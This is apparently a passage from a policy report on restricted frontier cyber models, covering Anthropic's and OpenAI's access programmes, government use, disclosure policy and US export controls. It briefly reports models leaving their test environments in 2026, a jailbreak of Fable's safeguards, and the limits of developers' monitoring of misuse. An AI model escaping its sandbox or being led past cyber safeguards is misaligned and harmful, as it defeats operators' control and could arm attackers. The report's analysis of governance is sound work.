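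OpenAI's version is the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reported 16 companies in it in August. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) divides them into service firms, such as Accenture, IBM and KPMG, and technology firms, such as Cloudflare and Fortinet. Partners can use either Daybreak tier, depending on the work. Customers buy the partner's service and get no access to the model.

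OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes two ways security vendors can use the company's cyber models to serve customers. In a product integration, the vendor builds a fixed task into its software. CrowdStrike, for example, uses the models to rank the risks in a customer's cloud systems and suggest repairs. In a managed service, the vendor's own staff operate the model and give the customer the result. SentinelOne's experts work this way when they analyse malicious software or look for evidence of a break-in.

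Anthropic divides the same territory into three. The table gives its position in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | What the customer gets | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Finished work, reviewed by the vendor's staff | Open to applications | Allowed for approved partners |
| Constrained product | Results from software whose model the customer can't direct | Open for defensive products, with data retention switched on | Allowed for approved partners |
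| Unconstrained product | A chance to prompt the model, or to see its raw output | Not available | Model access stays with the partner |

At the start of October, Anthropic accepted applications only for managed services. It has since opened the second category, but that category covers only defensive work, so a company still can't use it to sell software that breaks into networks automatically.

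In each application, the vendor explains how the offering works, who operates the model and what customers receive, and a named company officer signs off. The rule against raw output provides much of the protection, because a customer who saw everything the model wrote might learn how to exploit a flaw as well as how to repair it.

Some vendors may not be admitted. In October, Anthropic listed reasons it might refuse an organisation, including laws that could force the organisation to hand over what it learns. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the armed forces, intelligence agencies or the police. A large vendor with many commercial customers could avoid this extra caution even if it sells to the same agencies as a small contractor that faces it. The contractor may do better with OpenAI, which counts defence and law enforcement organisations among those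 already using Daybreak.

### Partners that are also competitors

Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic to sell AI models, and both were among the first companies to use its most restricted model, Mythos. They could compare it with their own models on code they knew well. In return, Anthropic keeps participants' data by default, and data from Google's engineers could include unpatched flaws in Google's products. Each side therefore shares something sensitive with a competitor, which may be one reason the early agreements included strict confidentiality.

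Confidentiality creates a second problem when a partner finds a flaw in somebody else's code. Suppose two competitors use the same open-source library in their products, and only one is a Glasswing partner. The partner can fix its own copy at once, while its competitor stays exposed until the library's maintainers publish a patch. A security vendor could likewise protect its own customers against a flaw that its competitors don't know about.

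Partners had asked for secrecy themselves. Babu reports in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* that they wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would single them out. These ordinary worries don't suggest a plan to harm outsiders. Anthropic's policy change in May helped, but it leaves sharing to the partners' discretion, so a company that knows of a competitor's flaw may still decide not to warn the competitor.

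### The competition-law argument

Madhavi Singh set out the legal case against Glasswing in *The Antitrust Risks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the 'AI Avengers'*, published in April by ProMarket, a competition-policy site at the University of Chicago. She argues that the project could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that restrain trade, in two ways. Large competitors exchange technical information and best practices in private, which could lead them to align their behaviour in the market. They also get a model that their rivals can't have, which could amount to a collective refusal to deal.

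Singh argues that if Google can secure its products with Mythos and smaller competitors cannot, the competitors' products will be easier to attack once a similar model becomes public, and customers will have a reason to prefer Google's. She makes the same point about CrowdStrike and smaller security firms without access. Analysts at ABI Research agree that the arrangement adds to existing differences in market power, but they call it practical because it starts with the companies whose flaws could do the most damage.

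Singh's refusal-to-deal argument has a gap because US law generally lets a single supplier choose its customers. She needs an agreement among the partners to keep others out, but the public record mostly shows Anthropic doing the choosing. It helps her that Anthropic said its June expansion followed "close collaboration" with existing partners, the US government and others. Her case would be much stronger if CrowdStrike had advised against admitting a competitor. Nothing published suggests that it did, but a competition authority would want to see those conversations.

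Events since April have also weakened the claim that exclusion gives incumbents a lasting lead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached comparable cyber skills within weeks. Singh's example of browsers is a poor one because Google's competitor Mozilla also tested Mythos Preview. Since October, any security firm has been able to apply for a Mythos model. The advantage probably lasted months and was greatest for vendors, which could use the time to build products and sign customers.

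As a remedy, Singh suggests that companies ask the US Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department would currently challenge a proposed collaboration. The department issued such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate on protective equipment. A letter for Glasswing could limit information-sharing to security matters, set an end date for exclusivity and stop partners from using the model to improve their commercial products. The letter would make a later lawsuit less likely but wouldn't rule one out.

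That last condition now looks hard to apply, since developers encourage vendors to build the models into their products. The rest of the remedy still makes sense. ProMarket's *Antitrust and Competition* notes that AI companies have asked for an antitrust exemption so that they can coordinate their own regulation. A letter would be safer because it covers conduct that officials have examined, whereas an exemption would protect conduct that nobody has yet proposed.

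### What open-source maintainers got

Daniel Stenberg's experience with curl shows that an important project can be invited and still wait. In his account, reproduced on bubbles.town, he signed the contract, weeks passed, and Anthropic's side told him of a hiccup. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, reported that somebody else eventually ran the model on his code and that it found a single vulnerability. He concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. His result is weak evidence about neglected code, because curl is only one program and was already well tested and had been through many other scans.

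In November, curl's maintainers had 45 reports from Anthropic's OSS Scanner to deal with, all sent in a single email. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the team's initial verdict. Five reports described real vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 described ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so its proposed patch would have created the flaw it warned about. That left the maintainers with work to do on 41 reports, and 11 of the bugs were still waiting when Stenberg wrote.

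Stenberg said the reports were high in quality but used the word "vulnerability" far too freely. He also thought that other people with AI tools would have found and reported many of the same problems. Curl needed someone to sort the model's output more than it needed access to a strong model. Stenberg may withdraw from the service if the findings stay this trivial.

### Subsidies for smaller defenders

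OpenAI has admitted more organisations in response to the charge of favouring large companies. In April its head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, told CNN that the company shouldn't reserve these tools for the "Fortune 50" or be the sole judge of who gets them (Gold, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). By early September it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces, while Glasswing had about 200 organisations in June. The totals aren't directly comparable, because many Daybreak users have only the Blue tier, which does little for the most dangerous requests. OpenAI also still decides every application itself, which gives it more discretion than Baker's remark suggests.

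OpenAI made the larger offer on 3 September, committing $1 billion to access, training and technical support for defenders with small budgets (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). Water systems, grid operators, local governments and community banks in the United States come first. A pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares security information among state and local bodies, will train a first group of public-sector and water-system staff. OpenAI had already offered states and utilities up to $1 million in credits and help after attacks on US water systems, and says that the teams repaired flaws without interrupting the water supply.

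Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* reports that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants defenders to use within six months. Supplying that credit probably costs OpenAI well under $1 billion. A utility that comes to rely on Daybreak will also have to pay for it or find new funding around March 2027. The offer therefore resembles a long free trial as much as a grant, though it is still valuable to a water company that couldn't otherwise pay.

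Anthropic is providing $35 million in credits for open-source software through its Defender Advantage Fund and plans to begin with a few large grants. It will support patching, automation, and attempts to make projects resistant to whole classes of attack, which could spare maintainers from repeatedly fixing the same kind of mistake.

Judging by Stenberg's backlog, programmes that pay for people suit maintainers better. OpenAI runs one such programme, Patch the Planet, with the security firm Trail of Bits, whose experts check the findings and test the patches before maintainers see them. By August, OpenAI reported that the programme had identified 858 issues across 41 projects and produced 263 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 143. Most of the issues had no patch yet. The Linux Foundation has separately announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security, to be spent on training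 and tools for maintainers.

### What a participant must govern itself

Admission can make a company a target. Security Boulevard (2026) reports that a group of unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview in April, within about two weeks of its announcement. In SiliconANGLE (2026), Justin Beals of the security startup Strike Graph argues that organisations with access become high-value targets and need continuous compliance checks. His company sells compliance software, but his argument is reasonable because developers do most of their checks at the start. In *The waitlist is not the control*, Kale (2026) similarly distinguishes being admitted by a vendor from being ready to use what it provides.

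A bank with 12 testers, 60 security analysts and 4,000 programmers might be approved for both Defense Access and Red Team Access. Anthropic advises participants to treat each tier like any other privileged access and to keep the tiers apart. The bank would put the testers in one workspace and the analysts in another, and add only those programmers who do security work. Everybody else would use the ordinary models. The bank would also have to remove people when they change jobs, which companies often forget to do. If the bank owns an insurer with its own Anthropic account, the insurer must apply separately.

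The bank then has to decide which systems the model may access. Its approval covers its own code, products and infrastructure, but not its payroll provider's servers, even though they hold the bank's data. A customer-service assistant built on Claude must run in a workspace without the looser safeguards. For each test, somebody with authority over the target should approve a list of machines and dates, and the network should block everything else. A written instruction to the model isn't enough, given how often models left their test environments in 2026.

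Review matters most after the model has found something. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, told Nextgov/FCW that companies need to know where they will start once they have access. A bank might fix flaws in internet-facing payment systems first and those on isolated machines later. A person should confirm each finding before it joins the repair queue, and a second person should approve the patch. Companies should protect the list of unrepaired flaws as carefully as the login to the model.

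Somebody outside the testing team should also compare the logs with the approved list of machines. Anthropic's monitoring can't do this for the bank, because requests to the model don't show who owns the server.

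## Governments as users of restricted cyber models

A government department has to do the same security work as a bank, usually with older computers and fewer staff. Unlike banks, some government agencies also break into other people's systems as part of their lawful work.

### What agencies and developers want from each other

Many US agencies depend on old systems that are hard to protect and patch. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reported in April 2026 that advanced AI tools could help them find severe flaws faster. Suppose a benefits office runs a payment program that its own staff wrote 30 years ago. No manufacturer will send a patch, the staff who understood the code have retired, and the office can't switch the program off because claimants live on the payments. A model that reads the code and explains where an attacker could get in would be more useful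 to this office than to a company that replaces its software every few years.

Thin staffing is a less convincing reason for governments to use these models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects US civilian federal networks and helps infrastructure operators. *The AI arms race everyone's ignoring* (Federal News Network, 2026), a June commentary by an employee of Xint, which uses AI to find security flaws, says CISA had lost a third of its workforce and faced a proposed budget cut of $500 million. It also criticises the United States for learning to find flaws in bulk without any policy for handling the results. A model can do some of the missing analysts' reading, but an agency short of engineers would face the same repair backlog as open-source maintainers.

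Governments are large customers for developers. Anthropic was negotiating a $200 million contract with the Pentagon when the two fell out in February, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*. Agencies also know things about attackers that companies don't. Sasha Baker of OpenAI told federal officials in April that the company hoped to build channels for sharing threat intelligence.

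Public-sector participants also give a programme legitimacy. A company that turns some defenders away can justify its choices more easily if it admits the people who protect hospitals and water supplies. This gives developers less political protection than they might hope. At least two federal agencies were using a Mythos model by June, but the government still forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

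### From a demonstration to routine use

In April, a week after launching GPT-5.4-Cyber, OpenAI demonstrated the model in Washington to about 50 federal security practitioners, most of whom oversaw day-to-day cyber work. A person familiar with the programme told Axios that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers. OpenAI was working to give state governments access. By then, Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview to at least two federal bodies.

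The White House moved more slowly. In mid-April, Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, told Cabinet departments that his office was arranging safeguards "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies", according to The Indian Express's *White House to give US agencies Anthropic Mythos access*. He gave no date. On 10 June, agencies were still asking for the model and for instructions on using it, according to *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). A day later, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) described a proposal for CISA to scan federal agencies' networks with it.

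On 17 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that CISA had gained access to the model about a week earlier and that the White House had set no clear parameters for its use. Without such parameters, it's hard to know whether CISA may scan another department's systems without asking, which agencies may see the results, or how fast a department must fix the problems CISA finds.

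By July, CISA was using Mythos to audit government software. Three people told Reuters that the agency's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which runs security assessments and hacking exercises across government, was scanning stored source code, and two of them said it had found a large number of flaws. Reuters couldn't establish how much code the team had covered or how serious the flaws were, according to CNA's *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*. Scanning stored code is a cautious way to start because it can't knock a live service offline, as scanning a working network might.

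On 4 August, Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that agencies could use GPT-5.6, one of OpenAI's general models, through a version of ChatGPT Enterprise authorised under FedRAMP, the federal scheme for checking the security of cloud services. The report came weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

The most ambitious request came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks. On 27 August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said it was talking to developers because it wanted "access to all the models". He didn't name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). According to ExecutiveGov (*Tim Kosiba*), the access could mean using a company's hosted service, running a model inside a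 government-controlled environment, or testing the security of classified networks. Kosiba tied the talks to the government's voluntary testing of models before release, so the NSA wants to examine new models as well as use them.

### The half-price agreement

On 10 September OpenAI and the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, announced an agreement that runs from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028. OpenAI made the same offer to state, local and tribal governments. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) puts the eligible workforce at about 23 million people, of whom more than a million already had ChatGPT.

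| | Ordinary terms | Government terms until the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT licence | $15 per user per month | $0 |
| Usage | Standard price | Half price, with no minimum |
| Daybreak Blue | Individual application, standard price | Approval for every verified government body, half price |
| Daybreak Red | Individual application, standard price | Individual application, standard price |

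The biggest change since April is to the approval rule. OpenAI used to vet each agency as it would a company, but for Blue it now needs only to verify that the applicant is a government body. Many of the roughly 90,000 local governments in the United States are small towns with no security staff, and a thief could probably take over their accounts easily. The danger is modest because Blue barely changes how often a model complies with the riskiest requests.

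The benefit has limits for the same reason. OpenAI has fixed the price of Blue for 27 months but not the list of models on which Blue loosens the safeguards. In late November Blue didn't loosen them on the newest models, so a city that signed up in October to get fewer refusals on those models would not have got them. An agency that wants to prove a flaw by exploiting it needs Red and pays the full price.

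Suppose a town has 20 employees using the service, and their usage would cost $2,000 a month at standard prices. Licences would bring the ordinary bill to $2,300 a month. Under the discount agreement the town pays $1,000 a month, which saves it about $35,000 over 27 months. If list prices haven't changed and nobody renews the offer, the bill will rise to $2,300 a month in January 2029.

A town that would otherwise have nothing has a strong case for accepting the discount, since it can leave at any time and the price is fixed for longer than most public budgets. But a very low price can settle the choice of supplier before anyone has compared the products, and rivals must match it or lose the customer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all used such pricing, offering federal agencies their assistants for $1 or less in 2025. A sensible buyer would take the discount, budget for the full price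 in 2029 and test at least one alternative before then.

### One supplier or several

Relying on a single developer has advantages for an agency. Each additional model needs its own contract, security approval and staff training, and requires sharing sensitive data with another company. A supplier that knows the agency well can also adapt its product. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reported in June that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the NSA to guide its use of Mythos and customise the model.

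The best argument against governments relying on restricted cyber models is the June shutdown of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which lasted until 1 July. CISA's model, Mythos Preview, was not shut down, but an agency that had built its response to break-ins around Mythos 5 would have lost access to the model for more than two weeks.

The Pentagon had already shown that an agency can lose a supplier for reasons unrelated to the product. When Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation in September, and its ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models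 was a security risk. That reasoning would apply to any developer that keeps control of its model, and trusted access depends on that control.

A national security directive in June told defence and intelligence agencies to diversify their suppliers, according to ExecutiveGov. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported in April that Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks, was building systems that could switch between models from any vendor. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said the infrastructure should work even if operators wanted "an open-source made-in-China model". A commentary on Lawfare, a national security law site, argued that the NSA and Cyber Command need Claude without its cyber safeguards for both offence and defence, but shouldn't settle on it because another model may soon be better.

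Switching models is difficult because a replacement may refuse requests that the old model answered, miss flaws that it caught or exceed its limits in new ways. The agency therefore has to keep a set of test cases and rerun them with each switch. The NSA and CISA have the resources to do this. A town with 20 users can probably rely on one supplier and a conventional scanner kept in working order.

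### OpenAI's extra terms for government work

OpenAI's August 2026 addendum contained separate conditions called Government Trusted Access for Cyber, which apply on top of the rules for all participants. An organisation may use this access only for lawful defensive work that supports an approved government mission, a government environment or "government-validated protected infrastructure". The last category lets in private companies, so a power company could qualify for work on its control systems if the government had validated them as protected infrastructure. OpenAI doesn't explain in the terms who approves a mission.

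The terms also prohibit offensive operations, unauthorised access, deploying or improving malware, stealing credentials or data, phishing, sabotage and denial-of-service attacks. This could affect a government's own red teams, which often send colleagues fake phishing emails as authorised tests. The government list omits the exception for authorised testing in OpenAI's general rules, although OpenAI presents the list as consistent with its usage policies. The sensible reading is that authorised tests remain allowed, but a careful agency would get that confirmed in writing.

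Contractors face a narrower limit. A defence company that runs the security centre for an air force base, for example, may use the model to investigate an intrusion at the base, but not to check its own payroll system, develop a product or serve another client. For that work it would have to apply as an ordinary business. The rule prevents a contractor from using one government job to gain general access, though it relies on the contractor to keep the two kinds of work separate.

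When OpenAI opened Blue to every government body in September, it didn't say whether these conditions would apply to all of them.

### Who would notice a breach

An intelligence officer could ask a model for an exploit against a common office router, saying that the agency wants to test its own routers. The explanation would be plausible and might be true. If a colleague used the exploit a month later to enter a foreign ministry's network, OpenAI's logs would still show only an ordinary defensive request.

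The developer would see still less if the model ran inside the agency. In May 2026 General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and Cyber Command, set up a task force to work out how commercial models could run safely on the most classified networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. A developer could not monitor the model's use there as it monitors a bank's. Its engineers might work alongside the agency's staff, as Anthropic's reportedly do at the NSA, but secrecy laws would stop them from telling their company's safety team about an operation.

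Government overseers can examine operations that the developer can't see. Inspectors general investigate agencies from within, and the intelligence committees of Congress can demand secret briefings. But they check whether an operation was lawful and properly authorised. Entering a foreign ministry's network may meet both tests and still break OpenAI's terms, so an inspector could review the whole operation and find no violation of the rules they enforce.

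OpenAI could suspend an agency if it discovered a breach, but it might recover little money because of the addendum's exemption for government bodies. It would also be cutting off a customer that can restrict its products and exclude it from contracts, and those involved would remember Anthropic's experience in February. The ban on offensive operations is therefore useful for making clear what OpenAI has agreed to supply, and an honest agency will follow it, but it is almost impossible to enforce against an intelligence service that decides to ignore it.

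The only public evidence of offensive use comes from press reports about Anthropic's model, Mythos, which OpenAI's terms don't cover. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says the NSA first ran Mythos on its own systems and then looked for flaws in Microsoft's. In June the Financial Times reported that the agency was exploring offensive uses. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* contrasted this with the model's stated purpose of helping institutions build defences. One person close to the arrangement thought Mythos would help in entering networks in China and Iran. It is unclear whether anyone has used it in a live operation. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic didn't comment.

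### A flaw worth keeping

Suppose an NSA analyst uses Mythos to check Windows on the agency's own machines and finds a zero-day that gives an intruder full control. If the NSA tells Microsoft, hundreds of millions of computers will be safer once their owners install the patch. If the agency keeps quiet, its hackers can use the flaw against a foreign army that also runs Windows. A ban on using the model for offensive operations doesn't clearly rule this out, because the analyst used the model defensively, and the developer's rules cover the model rather than the analyst's report of the flaw.

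The NSA has withheld some software flaws and reported others to the vendor. It kept a Windows flaw secret for years and built an exploit for it called EternalBlue, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many owners hadn't installed it. In May the WannaCry ransomware used the exploit to spread around the world and disrupted hospitals across England. In January 2020 the agency told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates.

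Keeping a flaw secret is useful only until someone else finds it, and AI shortens that time. The security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in an online shop in April 2026 and learned that ten people had reported it before him within six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Another researcher agreed a five-day embargo on a kernel flaw with Linux distributors, but within hours outsiders who had independently found the same class of flaw made it public. Che's *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder* describes a shift from scarce to abundant zero-days. In Che's example, researchers used an OpenAI model to find a flaw in PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites, and reported it privately in August. Attempted break-ins began days before the developers announced their fix in late October.

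These cases don't prove that every hidden flaw will surface quickly. A chain of five subtle mistakes in an operating system is harder to find than a bug that lets a shop's customers pay nothing. An agency with a restricted model may have a few months in which hardly anyone else could find the hardest flaws. How long a flaw stays secret depends largely on who owns the software. Microsoft has had Mythos since April and can scan Windows with it, so a Windows flaw that the NSA keeps secret may not last long. A flaw in a router whose maker has no such model may stay secret for longer, and the router's owners are probably the least likely to get a patch in any case.

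When software flaws are abundant, an agency has less reason to keep any one of them secret, because an agency that loses one can find another. Abundance also makes disclosure less useful than it used to be, because maintainers already have thousands of reports waiting. Keeping a flaw secret does less harm to the public if nobody would have repaired it this year, but this argument is weak for software made by a company with engineers ready to fix it.

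### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government has a procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An "equity" here is an interest that an agency has in the outcome. The public rules date from November 2017 and work roughly as follows:

1. The agency that finds a flaw submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat informs the other member agencies, and those with an interest have five business days to agree or object.
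3. If they can't settle a disagreement, the Equities Review Board decides, by vote if necessary. Its members come from ten departments and agencies, among them Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce, Treasury and the CIA.
4. An agency that disputes the decision can take it to the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the manufacturer, within seven business days where possible. If it is to keep the flaw, the board looks at it again each year.

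The board weighs the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations against how many people use the product and how badly an attack would hurt them. It also considers harm to American companies and to relations with other countries.

The process covers newly discovered, non-public flaws in commercial, open-source and industrial software, whatever tool found them, so it applies to flaws that an agency finds with a restricted model. CISA's July findings would fall under it if they concerned widely used products. For flaws in code that only the government uses, the obvious course is to fix them.

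The process also fits AI findings badly. The government disclosed 39 flaws through it in 2023, while Anthropic had reported 5,087 to open-source maintainers by early November 2026. Ten departments can't debate flaws one at a time at that rate. An agency may hold thousands of unconfirmed candidates that it has little reason to submit, and it could avoid the process for a while by not checking them. A yearly review is also too slow if AISI is right that open-weight models trail the leading ones by four to seven months.

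Another gap is that the rules exempt flaws that agreements with partners prevent the government from disclosing, and the details of this exemption are classified. If a developer's contract restricted what an agency could do with a finding, the agency might have a reason to keep the flaw out of the ordinary process. Developers could close this gap by stating in government contracts that nothing in them prevents disclosure to the software's maker.

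Jason Healey and Michael Daniel argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that the United States needs to change how it decides which software flaws to keep secret, because AI will find so many more of them. Daniel oversaw that process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. A paper presented in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) also sees growing tension between offence and defence, and calls for governments, vendors and infrastructure operators to coordinate disclosure. A workable change would be to disclose by default any flaw a model finds in widely used software, and to make agencies justify each exception, which would expire after a few months. The NSA would lose some access abroad, but it would probably lose much of that access anyway, given how quickly others now find the same flaws.

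The government has also set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse created under the June executive order. It collects AI-found software flaws from companies, removes duplicates, checks the flaws and passes them to software makers. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run Gold Eagle, which discloses flaws through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley Rein. White House officials said in July that Gold Eagle would also use Mythos to look for flaws, according to The National CIO Review's *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses*.

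A company that sends an unpatched flaw to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse will want to know who else reads it. The executive order gave the NSA's director a consulting role in setting it up, according to Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*. That is reasonable on technical grounds, and nothing published suggests that the NSA takes flaws from Gold Eagle for its own operations. But the scheme's success depends on whether industry trusts it enough to share findings, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. A plain rule that no agency may use a submitted flaw offensively would have few drawbacks and help a lot.

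The conflict extended to encryption in December. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the government's AI testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, partly for fear that China might steal it. The NSA breaks codes and so had an interest in keeping quiet, but it publicly urged organisations to move to newer encryption. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but said these posed no immediate threat.

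The NSA's public warning favoured defence, although outsiders can't know what else the agency has learned or kept secret. It also had little to gain from silence once more than one company had the result. VandeHei adds that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows their release, so it can now influence when others get tools it wants for itself.

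## How the US government came to influence who gets access

The NSA's formal role in examining new models comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Officials argued over the order for much of May, and *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) described a dispute about whether the intelligence agencies should do more of the assessing. The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony but cancelled it hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other industry figures. The loudest objection was that a review would slow American developers in their race with China. Another was that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement. Twelve days later, Trump signed a revised text that cut the government's access from 90 days to 30, according to *'Voluntary' Until the Government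 Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026).

### What the order provides

The table follows the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) and adds what each clause leaves open.

| Clause | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 2(c) | CISA helps agencies, local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get cyber tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate" | Who pays, and what developers must supply |
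| 2(d) | The Treasury forms the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle | Its budget and terms of participation |
| 3(a) | Agencies build a classified test of cyber ability, and the NSA director decides which models are "covered frontier models" | The threshold, and any way to contest a decision |
| 3(b)(i) | A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered | Whether the NSA may designate a model without being asked |
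| 3(b)(ii) | A developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners" | What happens if officials object to the release |
| 3(b)(iii) | The developer and the government select the trusted partners together | The criteria, who has the last word, and how long early access lasts |
| 3(c) | Nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit | The use of other laws for the same purpose |
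| 5(c) | The order gives nobody a right that a court could enforce | Any remedy for a developer or a rejected partner |

The 30 days in clause 3(b)(ii) come before a release to partners. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* criticises press reports that described a 30-day review before release to the public. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 September and the NSA designates it the same day. The government could have the model to itself until 1 October. The banks and browser makers on the agreed list could then start using it, but no clause sets a date for anyone else to get access. In principle, the developer and the government could restrict the model to those partners indefinitely. Anthropic and OpenAI were already restricting models without an end date, but the order gave the government a say in who gets access.

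The order has no rule for a model that changes after its review. OpenAI made GPT-6 Cyber by training GPT-6 Astra further, and Tech Policy Press points out that such training can change what a model can do without using much computing power. Testing a model's abilities deals with such changes better than limiting computing power would, provided the developer submits the retrained model for another test.

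The choice of the NSA was also a change, because CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and its predecessor had examined OpenAI's and Anthropic's models since 2024 under publicly announced agreements. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI joined, and CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 assessments. A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order. Tillipman accepts that the government must keep its test questions secret, because developers would otherwise train their models to pass. She objects that the order also keeps the standard secret. She would have CAISI publish a common method and the NSA supply the classified details.

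Her division of labour seems better suited to a label that can affect a company's sales. The NSA knows more than CAISI about how attackers work, but it also wants these models for itself.

### The export directive of 12 June

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on a Friday evening, ten days after Trump signed the clause disclaiming any licence and three days after Fable 5 launched. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to the *Complaint* (2026) filed by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.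 Its other models stayed available.

The two sides gave different accounts of the cause. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports Sacks's version, in which a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government found a jailbreak of Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused.

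Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. By its account, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix the flaws, and the demonstration turned up a few minor, known flaws. GPT-5.5 and other public models could find the same flaws without any jailbreak. Outside testers, including the US government and AISI, had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

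Both accounts could be largely true. They agree that somebody got past a safeguard but differ over how much that person gained. Finding and fixing flaws is everyday defensive work, so the danger depends on whether the same method would have led to working exploits. Neither side has published enough to settle that. Two later reports favour Anthropic. Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable skills. According to The Free Press Journal, Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". But the new safeguards show that Anthropic found something to improve, so the government's request had more basis than the company's first statement acknowledged.

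On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, and on 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls entirely. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. For those few days, officials decided who could use a commercial model, and they did not publish the names of the approved organisations or the criteria for choosing them.

Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department, in its letter of 30 June, based the decision on Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos, and to work with the government on release protocols. The dispute was over one jailbreak, but the commitment on release protocols covers future models as well as current ones. The department reserved the right to impose a licence requirement again if Anthropic did not keep these commitments.

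### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the same day officials approved the partial return of Mythos 5. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it started with a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" in a public post and said OpenAI was working with officials to reach general availability as fast as it could. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both statements and an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

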